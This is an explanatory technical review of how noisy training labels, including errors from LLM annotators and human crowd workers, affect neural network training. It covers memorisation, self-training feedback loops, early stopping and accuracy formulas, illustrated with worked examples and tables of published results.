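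Language models can match or outperform crowd workers on fairly objective tasks, such as finding names in text, according to research cited in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Their labels can still contain many errors. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) used several kinds of prompt to have two models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, label names and other entities in four datasets. They then trained smaller models on machine-made labels and on clean ones, and tested them on clean labels.

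| Dataset | Entity types | F1 of the machine labels | Test F1, trained on machine labels | Test F1, trained on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 18 | 60.7–70.8 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench | 4 | 75.1–85.0 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR | 2 | 69.6–74.1 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold | 4 | 72.7–79.6 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

Training on machine labels lowered F1 by 9 to 17 points. The smaller models scored within about three points of the large models prompted directly on the test texts, so they had largely inherited the large models' accuracy. When Merdjanovska and colleagues used the clean labels to exclude every wrongly labelled token from training on NoiseBench, the score came close to that of training on clean labels. This suggests that the wrong labels caused most of the drop.

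Most words in a text are not part of any entity, and a model can label nearly all of those correctly while missing many names. An F1 of 70 therefore does not imply a noise rate ε of 30%.

Merdjanovska and colleagues sorted the errors into four kinds. In the sentence "Paris Hilton flew to Rome", a model may miss "Rome", mark "flew" as an entity, label "Paris Hilton" as a place, or mark only "Hilton" as the person. On the medical texts of BC5CDR, missed entities were the most common error with every prompt, and wrong entity types made up at most 0.6% of errors. On NoiseBench, the mix of errors depended on the prompt. With a basic prompt, 43% of gpt-oss-120b's errors were entities that did not exist. With a prompt from an optimisation method called EvoPrompt, 50% of the same model's errors were wrong entity types.

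Machine labels did less damage in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026). The task was to decide whether an answer written by a language model was faithful to a source document. Another language model labelled the answers with 74.9% accuracy. Individual human annotators were about 77% accurate after training, but they sorted single sentences into four classes, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. A classifier trained on the machine labels was 70.1% accurate when tested against labels that several people had checked, compared with 72.7% for one trained on human-verified labels. The task was hard even with good labels, so there was less accuracy to lose.

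Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, so current error rates may be lower. Better models may not remove every error, however, because some texts are ambiguous. Xu and colleagues tried to separate the errors caused by the task from those caused by the model, using four tasks with ordered classes, such as grading a sentence's grammar on a four-level scale. They called an error a *boundary* error if the label was one level off and a *conceptual* error if it was two or more levels off. Two graduate students labelled some of the same material with the same instructions. If people make a given type of error on a share h of the items and the model makes it on a share m, the method divides the model's errors as follows:

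errors due to the task = h·m / (h + m)

errors due to the model = m² / (h + m)

GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. By this calculation, nearly all the improvement came from a reduction in errors due to the model, while errors due to the task changed by less than one percentage point.

Part of that result comes from the formula itself. Suppose people make boundary errors on 20% of items, and switching to a better model lowers the model's rate from 30% to 20%. The part the formula assigns to the task falls only from 12% to 10%, while the part it assigns to the model falls from 18% to 10%. The formula also ignores whether the people and the model were wrong about the same items. Ambiguous texts plausibly limit accuracy, but these percentages are weak evidence of where the limit lies.

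### Why machine errors repeat and agreement proves little

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) attributes human labelling errors to the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the annotator, and temporary conditions such as tiredness. When many people share the work, their tendencies differ and their lapses fall on different items, so some of the errors cancel out. A program that labels a whole dataset applies one set of tendencies to all of it. A rule that mislabels one sentence because of its form will mislabel every sentence of that form, and a language model that applies the wrong definition of a class is likely to do so throughout. The resulting noise is instance-dependent. A validation set labelled by the same program contains the same mistakes, so testing on it does not reveal them.

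Using several labellers and taking a majority vote seems like an obvious safeguard. How much it helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three labellers are each wrong 20% of the time on a two-class task. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

Suppose three models each choose between two labels and are wrong on 20% of examples. If their errors are independent, taking the majority vote cuts the error rate to 10.4%. If all three are wrong on the same examples, the error rate stays at 20%.

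Real labellers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose all three mislabel the same 10% of the examples, and each makes independent errors on the rest that bring its overall error rate to 20%.

| Errors | All three agree | Wrong when all three agree | Majority vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 52% | 1.5% | 10.4% |
| Half of them shared | 73% | 13.8% | 13.1% |
| Identical | 100% | 20% | 20% |

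In these cases, agreement rises as the combined labels get worse, so someone who sees only the votes might prefer the three labellers in the bottom row, who never disagree. Adding labellers doesn't solve the problem either, because in the middle row even a hundred would be wrong about the 10% of examples that mislead everyone.

Human annotators also share errors. In an illustration by Chew and colleagues, two annotators both label the claim "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" as unverifiable, although the correct label is "false". The annotators trained by Chen and colleagues were about 77% accurate individually and 89% accurate when two of them agreed. If their errors were independent, agreed labels would have been about 92% correct with two classes, and normally more with four. The observed 89% is lower, which suggests that some items misled both annotators.

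Shared errors are a particular concern when all the votes come from one language model. Xu and colleagues tested self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question five times and the most common answer becomes the label. Voting can remove accidental differences between the runs, but if the model misunderstands the class definition, it will probably give the same wrong answer most of the time. Votes from different models or unrelated labelling functions may be more independent, but checking this requires some correct labels.

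### Training on a model's own predictions

A pseudo-label is a model's prediction used as a label to train a model, often the same one. In self-training, a common form of this method, a network first learns from the available labelled examples. It then predicts the classes of unlabelled examples, and predictions above a chosen confidence level become labels. The network trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process repeats.

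Training a network on its own predictions can strengthen a mistake. Suppose a network looks at the dark silhouette of a dog and gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and "chicken" 0.1. If "cat" becomes the pseudo-label, the cross-entropy loss pushes the cat score up by 0.4 and the dog score down by 0.3. The correct label would have pushed the dog score up by 0.7 and the cat score down by 0.6. After training on the pseudo-label, the network is likely to be more confident that this picture and similar silhouettes show cats. It may now classify some silhouettes as cats that it previously classified as dogs, and these get the wrong pseudo-label in the next round.

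A high confidence threshold would exclude this picture at first, because a prediction of 0.6 is fairly uncertain. It would still admit mistakes that the network makes confidently, and training on those could raise the network's confidence in similar mistakes until they also pass the threshold.

An alternative is to keep the predicted probabilities as a "soft" label. The label then equals the prediction, so the loss does not push any score up or down until the prediction changes. The soft label preserves the mistake but does not immediately strengthen it.

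Irvin and colleagues used soft labels of this kind for the uncertain findings in CheXpert. They first trained a network without the uncertain labels, then replaced only those labels with the network's predicted probabilities and trained on the result. Measured against the judgements of three radiologists, this gave slightly better results than ignoring the uncertain labels on all five findings they tested. AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with the finding above one without it, rose by 0.001 to 0.015. These gains are small compared with the measurement uncertainty, so the experiment shows neither a clear benefit nor any sign of a spreading error.

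The risk is probably greater when predictions can also replace the original labels. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a "confirmation bias loop" in methods that update labels throughout training, in which a model amplifies its own wrong predictions. Their correction method, CANOLA, therefore changes no labels until the training loss has stabilised. Nguyen and colleagues expect the loop when wrong labels outnumber correct ones, or when some wrong labels are easy to learn. The emphysema labels in ChestX-ray14 have both problems. A network trained on them could confidently predict "emphysema" for new images of air under the skin, and each of those predictions could become another wrong label.

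## How a network comes to fit wrong labels

Given enough training, a deep network can reproduce nearly every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated an extreme case of this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label and trained standard image classifiers without changing any other settings. The images contained no information about their new labels, so a network could only get them right by fitting each one individually.

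A small version of Google's Inception network reached 100% training accuracy on these random labels, the same as on the true ones. On the test images, the network trained on true labels was 85.75% accurate, while the one trained on random labels was 9.78% accurate, about as good as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of more than a million random labels.

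Standard safeguards against overfitting did not reliably prevent this. Weight decay penalises large parameter values, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. The ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels with both in use. But a smaller network, AlexNet, failed to learn random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that some two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n examples, each consisting of d numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 parameters would be enough, and the small Inception network has 1.65 million. The proof only shows that suitable parameter values exist, but the experiments show that ordinary training can find them.

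When only some of the labels were random, the networks again fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had evidently still learned something from the correct labels.

### Why the true class comes first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) examined the order in which networks fit their training examples. They randomised 20% to 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, and then declined. They also trained a network from 100 random starting points for one epoch, a single pass through the training set. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run, which suggests that these examples share simple patterns that a network learns quickly.

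The gradient of the cross-entropy loss explains why shared patterns have an advantage. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, write it as

gradient = (1/n) Σ_i J_i·(p_i − y_i)

Here n is the number of training examples. The prediction minus the label, p_i − y_i, is the slope of the loss introduced earlier. It equals the predicted probability of each class, with 1 subtracted for the labelled class. J_i measures how much each parameter affects each class score for image i. Training moves the parameters opposite to the gradient.

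A wrong label changes only the difference p_i − y_i. The factor J_i determines which other images the resulting step affects. If the network represents two images similarly, a step that raises the dog score of one will also raise the dog score of the other.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 similar photographs of dogs, of which 80 have the label "dog" and 20 the label "cat". One of the 20 shows a terrier on a patterned blanket. The classes are cat, dog and chicken, and the untrained network gives each a probability of one third. As long as the network cannot tell the 100 photographs apart, their pushes on the shared dog score simply add up:

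| p(dog) for all 100 images | Upward push from 80 correct labels | Downward push from 20 wrong labels | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 46.7 up |
| 0.60 | 32.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 up |
| 0.80 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 |

At the start of training, the terrier's own label pushes its dog score down by 0.33. In this early-learning phase, the other photographs push the score up by more, so the network soon predicts "dog" for the terrier despite its label.

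If the photographs were identical, training would stop at a probability of 0.8 for "dog", and the network would never fit the 20 wrong labels. But their details differ. At that point, the gradient for the dog score, p_i − y_i, is 0.8 for each wrong label and −0.2 for each correct one. These gradients cancel on the features that all the dogs share, but no other photograph has the terrier's blanket, so nothing cancels the gradient that links its pattern to "cat". Training continues until the network predicts "cat" for this photograph.

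Liu and colleagues proved that a similar sequence occurs without a deep network, in a classifier that draws a straight boundary between two clusters of points in a space with many dimensions. At first, the gradient mostly moves the classifier towards the true boundary because most labels are correct. As the classifier improves, the correctly labelled points contribute less to the gradient and the wrongly labelled points contribute more. The gradient then turns towards directions that don't help to separate the true classes, and a space with enough dimensions has enough of these directions to fit every wrong label.

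The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) notes that the gradients from wrong labels may partly cancel each other early in training, while the gradients from patterns shared by a class add up. Under symmetric noise, for example, one mislabelled dog image may push the network towards "cat" and another towards "chicken".

Liu and colleagues used this analysis to design a training method called early-learning regularisation. It adds a term to the loss that rewards agreement with the network's own earlier predictions:

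extra term = (λ/n) Σ_i log(1 − Σ_c p_ic·t_ic)

Here p_ic is the current probability of class c for image i, t_ic is a target based on earlier predictions, and λ sets the term's strength. Suppose the current and earlier predictions for the terrier are both 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". The wrong label pushes the dog score down by 0.8, and the extra term pushes it up by 0.3λ, so the two cancel when λ is about 2.7. For a correctly labelled dog, the extra term adds to the label's upward push and keeps it from fading.

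In a test on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random, a standard network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images and later switched to the wrong labels. A network trained with the extra term did not switch. The method relies on the earlier predictions being right, which is not always the case.

### Timing the change

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured when the change happens. They trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. It had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and ten outputs. Before training, they changed a chosen share of the labels in each class to a random wrong digit (symmetric noise). They trained the network for 200 epochs with ten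 random seeds per noise rate. Because they knew the true labels, they could check after every epoch whether the network predicted the true class or the wrong label for each mislabelled digit.

| Noise rate ε | Mislabelled digits predicted as true class at epoch 5 | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch when 10% of wrong labels fitted | Epoch when 50% fitted | Wrong labels fitted at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
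| 0.2 | 96.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 97.9% |
| 0.4 | 95.7% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 98.0% |
| 0.6 | 93.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 97.4% |
| 0.8 | 82.8% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 96.2% |

(The epochs are averages over the ten runs.)

The network recognised most of the mislabelled digits even when 80% of the labels were wrong, because the true class was still the most common label among similar images. The wrong labels were spread over nine classes, so each wrong class received only about 9% of the labels for a given digit, compared with 20% for the true class.

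Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before the network had fitted a tenth of the wrong labels. By epoch 200, accuracy had fallen from 97.3% to 85.5% at ε = 0.2 and from 86.3% to 20.0% at ε = 0.8.

These epoch numbers apply to a small network, easy images and artificial noise, and they also depend on the training algorithm. The main experiments used Adam, and none of the runs with wrong labels reached 99.9% training accuracy. When Baygorrea and Gomes switched to stochastic gradient descent with momentum, every run reached it, typically after 113 to 122 epochs. The order of events is more general, since Liu and colleagues also observed it with a much deeper network on photographs.

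Networks do not always fit correct labels first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones. They found the same order with a three-layer network on MNIST. In both cases, each training step used the whole training set instead of a small batch. Liu and Lu suggest that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient per example under these conditions. Image classifiers usually train on small batches, so this may matter little in practice, but a label fitted early is not necessarily correct.

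A network that has already fitted many wrong labels also fits new ones more easily. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) further trained two CIFAR-10 networks on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The first network, originally trained on clean labels, had a test accuracy of 95.36% and took 99 steps to fit the wrong label. The second, originally trained on a dataset with 50% label noise, had a test accuracy of 58.35% and took two steps. In ordinary training, other pictures of deer would have counteracted the wrong label, so the step counts are only useful for comparing the two networks.

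Fitting wrong labels does not necessarily erase what a network learned earlier. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) built a simple classifier from the activity of a network's inner layers. In nearly all their tests, it recognised the true classes of test images significantly better than the network's own output did, even though it was built using the same corrupted labels. For one network on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was up to 119% higher in relative terms. Liu and Lu found something similar in their addition networks. Keeping only the strongest repeating pattern in each unit's connections restored near-perfect test accuracy after training with 80% wrong labels. This method worked because the correct solution to modular addition has a known mathematical form, which image recognition lacks.

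### Defining memorisation

Baygorrea and Gomes counted a wrong label as memorised if the network predicted it. A stricter definition asks whether the network would still predict the label if that example were missing from the training set. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, introduced this definition, which gives each training example i a score:

mem(i) = P(network predicts label i | trained with example i) − P(network predicts label i | trained without example i)

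The score uses probabilities because two training runs on the same data can produce different networks, for example when they start from different random parameters. If 95% of networks trained with the terrier predict "cat" for it and 5% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A typical, correctly labelled dog might get 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because the network can learn its class from the other dogs.

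A high score does not prove that a label is wrong. Feldman argues that a network may need to memorise rare examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. A correctly labelled photograph of an unusual breed could therefore score as high as the terrier.

Calculating the score exactly takes a lot of computation. Feldman and Zhang (2020) explain in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that estimating it with a standard deviation of σ takes about 1/σ² training runs without each example. For σ = 0.1 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is roughly five million runs. Researchers can reduce the computation by training many networks on random subsets of the data and then, for each example, comparing the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

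### Wrong labels learned as a rule

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, applied this less compute-intensive method to a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by online workers, in which 17–18% of the labels were wrong. They selected the wrongly labelled images and an equal number of correctly labelled ones, and trained 1,500 networks, each without a random 30% of this selection. On average, each selected image was therefore left out of the training data for about 450 networks and included for about 1,050. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with artificial class-conditional noise that followed the same transition matrix T.

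More of the artificial errors than the human errors had low memorisation scores, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The score is the difference between how often networks predict an example's given label when they have trained on that example and when they have not, so it is low if both rates are low or both are high. Many of the artificial errors scored low because networks failed to learn the wrong label even when the examples were in the training set. The human errors included more cases in which networks predicted the wrong label whether or not they had trained on the example.

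Lim and colleagues looked more closely at human errors for which both probabilities were above 0.6. In a map that placed similar images close together, some of these errors formed tight clusters. One group of deer was often labelled "horse", and one group of airplanes was labelled "ship" or "bird". Some of the deer looked like moose, so "deer" may not have been the right label for them either.

The arithmetic of the 100 dogs also applies when most of the labels are wrong. Suppose a dataset contains 100 similar pictures of moose-like deer, and workers labelled 70 of them "horse" and 30 "deer". The pushes on the shared features balance when the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.7, so it predicts "horse" for all 100, including the 30 with correct labels. Removing one mislabelled picture changes almost nothing, because the other 69 still push the network towards "horse". The network has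 learned the error as a rule, so the memorisation score of each wrong label is close to zero.

Whether this happens depends on the most common label among similar images, not on the overall noise rate. In the machine-labelled ChestX-ray14 dataset, for example, most images labelled "emphysema" showed air under the skin.

Baygorrea and Gomes found a milder form of this with asymmetric noise, where every mislabelled digit had the next digit's label. At a noise rate of 40%, the network predicted that wrong label for 21.0% of the mislabelled digits after one epoch. The figure would have been 19.4% if its predictions had been unrelated to which individual digits were mislabelled. Nearly all of this early agreement therefore came from a general tendency to predict the next digit.

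In another test, they replaced every label with a random wrong digit. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The labels were never correct, so the network learned to avoid the true digit.

Errors between similar classes are also harder to distinguish from correct labels during training. Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes for 40 epochs. They compared 80% noise spread evenly over the classes with 50% noise that followed the typical mistakes of image classifiers. The losses of correctly and wrongly labelled images overlapped more with the 50% noise, although fewer labels were wrong. This overlap is a problem for methods that use high loss to find errors.

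### Consequences for early stopping

If a network learns the true classes first and memorises wrong labels later, an obvious remedy is early stopping, which ends training between the two stages. The training loss can be a poor guide to when to stop. Baygorrea and Gomes tested a rule that stops training when the loss has fallen by less than 1% over five epochs. Test accuracy under this rule was 12 percentage points lower than at the best epoch for ε = 0.2 and 65 points lower for ε = 0.8, because the loss keeps falling while the network fits wrong labels.

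Another rule, Label Wave, needs no clean labels. It tracks how many training images change their predicted class from one epoch to the next. This number falls as the network learns the shared patterns and rises again once memorisation begins. Stopping at the first minimum lost at most 1.1 points with the best settings and up to 5.6 with others. Label Wave also worked under the asymmetric noise, losing about one point on average, probably because the true class was still the most common label for every digit in these tests.

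Large networks may not need early stopping. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled pictures and 1,400 pictures of automobiles with random "cat" or "dog" labels. Small and shallow networks became less accurate on new cats and dogs as they fitted the automobiles. Larger, deeper convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, reached their best accuracy after fitting every random label, with little or no decline afterwards. This may be because a network with more capacity can fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from real data, as Arpit and colleagues had suggested.

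Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found the same behaviour when they gave random labels to cats and dogs instead of automobiles, so it does not seem to depend on automobiles looking different enough for their labels to be fitted separately. A random choice between two classes is right half the time, so 20% random labels means only about 10% wrong ones, far fewer than in most of the other experiments. The comparison is also between epochs of the same run, so it shows that stopping earlier would not have helped, but not that the wrong labels did no harm.

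They also analysed a simpler mathematical model, which makes predictions using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. One part of this measure lets the model learn the shared rule, and another lets it fit individual labels. Depending on the balance between the two, the test error either reached its minimum partway through training or kept falling until the model had fitted every label. The lowest error occurred at the boundary between these cases, where the model fitted every random label. This proves that fitting all the noise can be the best choice, but it does not explain how large networks arrive at a similar balance.

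Early stopping has a more basic limitation when the wrong labels follow a pattern that the network can learn. The moose-like deer labelled "horse" look alike, so the network can learn their label while it is learning to recognise ordinary horses. There may be no epoch at which it has learned the true classes but not this mistake. Early-learning regularisation has the same weakness, since the earlier predictions it preserves would already be "horse". Accuracy might also fall little from its peak, as it tends to under web noise, because the wrong labels would already have lowered the peak.

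The evidence for this limitation is indirect. Lim and colleagues created artificial noise by changing the labels of whole clusters of similar images, then compared it with noise concentrated near the boundaries between classes, using both standard training and several methods designed for noisy labels. At a noise rate of 35% on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 4.5 to 9 percentage points lower with clustered noise than with boundary noise. They did not test early stopping on its own, so their results do not show exactly how much clustered noise weakens it.

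## How much test accuracy is lost as the share of wrong labels rises

A network that has fitted all its wrong labels still classifies many new images correctly. Its test accuracy depends on the noise rate, the amount of training data and which images have the wrong labels. At a noise rate of 60%, researchers have measured accuracies from 7% to more than 80%.

### The prediction for a network that fits every label

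Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) argue in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* that a network that fits its noisy training labels mislabels new images at the rates in the transition matrix T. If 18% of the cats in the training set are labelled "dog", the network predicts "dog" for about 18% of new cats. To fit labels that conflict with those of similar images, the network has to divide its inputs into many small regions and give each region the label of the training image inside it. A new cat falls into one of these regions and gets a training cat's label, so new cats are mislabelled as often as training cats.

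The argument requires class-conditional noise, a network with enough capacity to fit the labels, and test images of the same kind as the training images. The network is then right about an image of class i with probability T_ii, and averaging over the classes gives

clean accuracy = Σ_i P(Y=i)·T_ii = 1 − ε

A test set whose own labels contain the same noise gives a lower score. The network's prediction and the label on the image are then two independent draws from the same row of T. Both are class j with probability T_ij × T_ij, so for images of class i

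accuracy against noisy labels = Σ_j T_ij²

With symmetric noise and c classes, the correct class contributes (1 − ε)² to this sum. Each of the c − 1 wrong classes contributes (ε/(c − 1))², which brings the total to

(1 − ε)² + ε²/(c − 1)

For ten classes and ε = 0.4, the accuracy is 60% against clean labels and 0.36 + 0.16/9 = 37.8% against noisy labels. The prediction and the label are both correct for 36% of the images, and they agree on a wrong class for another 1.8%. With asymmetric noise, all the errors for a class go to one other class, so the second term becomes ε² = 0.16 and the accuracy against noisy labels is 52%. The invented collection of cats, dogs and chickens, with a noise rate of 21.2%, would give 78.8% against clean labels and 67.2% against noisy ones.

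To test the prediction, Chen, Liao and colleagues changed some labels in CIFAR-10, trained a 110-layer network on half of the images and tested it on the other half. The measured accuracies followed the formula across the range of noise rates. A few were slightly lower, as expected, because a network makes some mistakes even with clean labels. At 70% symmetric noise, the table of the network's predictions for each true class closely matched T.

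On MNIST, Baygorrea and Gomes also measured final accuracies near the prediction. They got 85.5% at ε = 0.2, where the prediction was 80%, and 20.0% at ε = 0.8, where it was 20%.

### Why more data can change the result

The formula applies to a network that has enough data to learn the classes, but little enough that it can still fit every label. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) illustrates what happens outside this range with a problem that has only eight possible inputs, four in each of two classes, where every label has a 25% chance of being wrong.

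With four training examples, the training set lacks some of the inputs, so it is impossible to predict how the classifier will label them. With eight examples, the classifier can fit every label, and it classifies about 75% of new inputs correctly. With 32 examples, the same input appears several times with conflicting labels. The classifier cannot fit them all, so it does best by choosing the most common label for each input. In the illustration, that label is the true class for all eight inputs, so the classifier scores only 75% on its training labels but 100% on clean ones.

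| Size of training set | Accuracy on noisy training labels | Accuracy on clean test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Too small to learn the classes | About 100% | Low and variable |
| Large enough to learn the classes, small enough to fit every label | About 100% | About 1 − ε |
| Too large to fit every label | About 1 − ε | Close to 100% |

Chen, Ye and colleagues observed the same progression in two small neural networks, one that learned to separate two rings of points and one that learned to separate two crescents. As they added examples with an average noise rate of 25%, training accuracy fell from about 100% towards 75%, while clean accuracy rose from about 75% towards 100%.

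It is hard to say how many images a deep network would need for this. Chen, Ye and colleagues derive a limit on how far training accuracy can exceed accuracy on new examples with the same kind of noise. With high probability, the difference is at most

√( 8·(d·(ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / m )

Here m is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The VC dimension, d, measures the classifier's capacity as the largest number of points for which it can produce every possible labelling. The limit shrinks slowly to zero as m grows. With 1,000 examples per unit of d, it still allows a difference of about 26 percentage points. Some deep networks can fit more than a million random labels, so the theorem shows the direction of the effect but gives no usable estimate of its size.

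Data augmentation has a similar effect to adding images. It shows the network a slightly different version of each picture in every epoch, for example by shifting or mirroring it, which makes individual labels harder to fit. Chen, Ye and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. Its accuracy after the last epoch was 60.9% without augmentation, close to the formula's 60%, but rose to 70.1% with standard augmentation and 74.2% with a stronger kind. Many real networks probably fall between copying individual labels and following the majority.

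A published noise rate may not be the ε in the formula. A common recipe for "40% asymmetric noise" on CIFAR-10 changes 40% of the labels in only five of the ten classes, relabelling some trucks as automobiles and some deer as horses, for example. The overall noise rate ε is therefore 20%, and the predicted accuracy is 80%. In the same experiments, the measured accuracy at the last epoch was between 73.8% and 79.5%, depending on the augmentation.

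### Learning when most labels are wrong

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, reported results that seem to contradict the formula. They kept every correctly labelled example in a dataset and added a chosen number of randomly labelled examples for each one. When they added 100 per correct example on MNIST, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, because a random label is right a tenth of the time. The formula predicts 11% accuracy on clean test data, but their best network reached 91%.

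On CIFAR-10, a network reached 85% test accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one, whereas the formula gives 18%. On ImageNet, with five random labels for each correct one, the true class was among the network's five most likely classes for 70% of the test images.

These training sets were too large for the networks to fit every label. The MNIST set contained about six million examples, with each of the 60,000 digit images appearing 101 times under different labels. A typical picture of a 7 was labelled "7" about 11 times and each other digit about ten times. A network makes the same prediction for every copy of a picture, so it does best by predicting the most common label. The correct label leads by only about one copy per picture, but it has the same lead across thousands of similar pictures.

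Repeating images does not seem to be essential. Rolnick and colleagues got almost identical results when they took 2,500 correctly labelled digits and drew the randomly labelled ones from the rest of MNIST, so that no image appeared twice.

In most experiments on label noise, raising the noise rate also reduces the number of correct labels. At 90% noise, only 6,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training labels would be right. Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of correct labels fixed as they added noise, and found that losing correct labels does more harm than adding wrong ones. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one (22,000 examples in total), and about 10,000 when there were 50 (510,000 in total). A network can therefore tolerate a very high noise rate, but only if the dataset grows faster than the ratio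 of random to correct labels.

The most important condition is that the true class remains the most common label. In one experiment with 20 noisy labels for each clean one, Rolnick and colleagues directed a growing share of the errors to a single wrong class. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that class was almost as common as the true one. In all these experiments, the chance of an error depended at most on the true class, and none included groups of similar images whose most common label is wrong, such as the moose-like deer that workers often labelled "horse".

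### The cost of human errors

Wei and colleagues collected human labels for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images, which also have clean labels, so the damage from human mistakes can be measured. The 747 workers who labelled CIFAR-10 produced three labels per image, which Wei and colleagues combined in several ways. The "aggregate" set uses the majority vote, and 9.0% of its labels are wrong. Three "random" sets each use one worker's label per image, and 17.2% to 18.1% of these labels are wrong. The "worst" set uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one, so 40.2% of its labels are wrong. Each CIFAR-100 image was labelled by one worker, and 40.2% of those labels are wrong.

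The researchers then trained a standard 34-layer network on each set and tested it on clean labels. For comparison, they made artificial class-conditional noise with the same transition matrix T as the human labels. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training labels | Noise rate | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, artificial errors with the same T |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | – | 92.9% | – |
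| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker (three sets) | 17.2–18.1% | 85.0–86.5% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, worst label | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | – | 76.7% | – |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

The majority vote removes about half of the errors in a single worker's labels but recovers only one to three points of accuracy. Most of the remaining errors are on examples that at least two of the three workers labelled wrongly, so they probably follow patterns that a network can learn too.

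The size of the loss also depends on the training method. *Step-E* (2025) reports a single run in which a smaller network reached 83.9% accuracy with the majority-vote labels, compared with 85.9% with clean labels. This two-point loss is smaller than the five points Wei and colleagues found.

At a noise rate of 40.2%, the formula predicts a clean accuracy of 59.8%, but the measured accuracy was 77.7%. One reason for the gap is that Wei and colleagues used standard augmentation, which made a difference of about nine points in experiments by Chen, Ye and colleagues.

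Another possible reason is the choice of epoch. Wei and colleagues trained for 100 epochs but do not state whether their figures come from the last epoch or the best one. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) reports accuracy at the epoch with the best validation score in one table and at the last epoch in another. The difference can be large. With standard augmentation and 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Chen, Ye and colleagues measured 70.1% at the last epoch and 86.1% at an epoch chosen with a validation set. Wei and colleagues' 86.7% for artificial noise is close to the second figure, though this may be a coincidence because the networks and the noise were different. Because the epoch is not stated, the 77.7% is weak evidence about what happens when a network trains until it has fitted its labels.

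### Why human errors cost more than artificial ones with the same T

On CIFAR-10, human labelling errors lower test accuracy by four to nine points more than artificial errors do, even though classes are mislabelled as one another at the same rates in both. The two kinds of noise differ only in which images have the wrong labels.

Wei and colleagues tested this difference. They sorted the images of each class into five groups of similar pictures and calculated how often the workers chose each label in each group. If the errors depended only on the true class, these frequencies would have been nearly the same in all five groups, as they were for the artificial labels. For the human labels, the frequencies differed far more than chance could explain (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). When each class was tested individually, nine of the ten showed the effect, with automobiles the exception.

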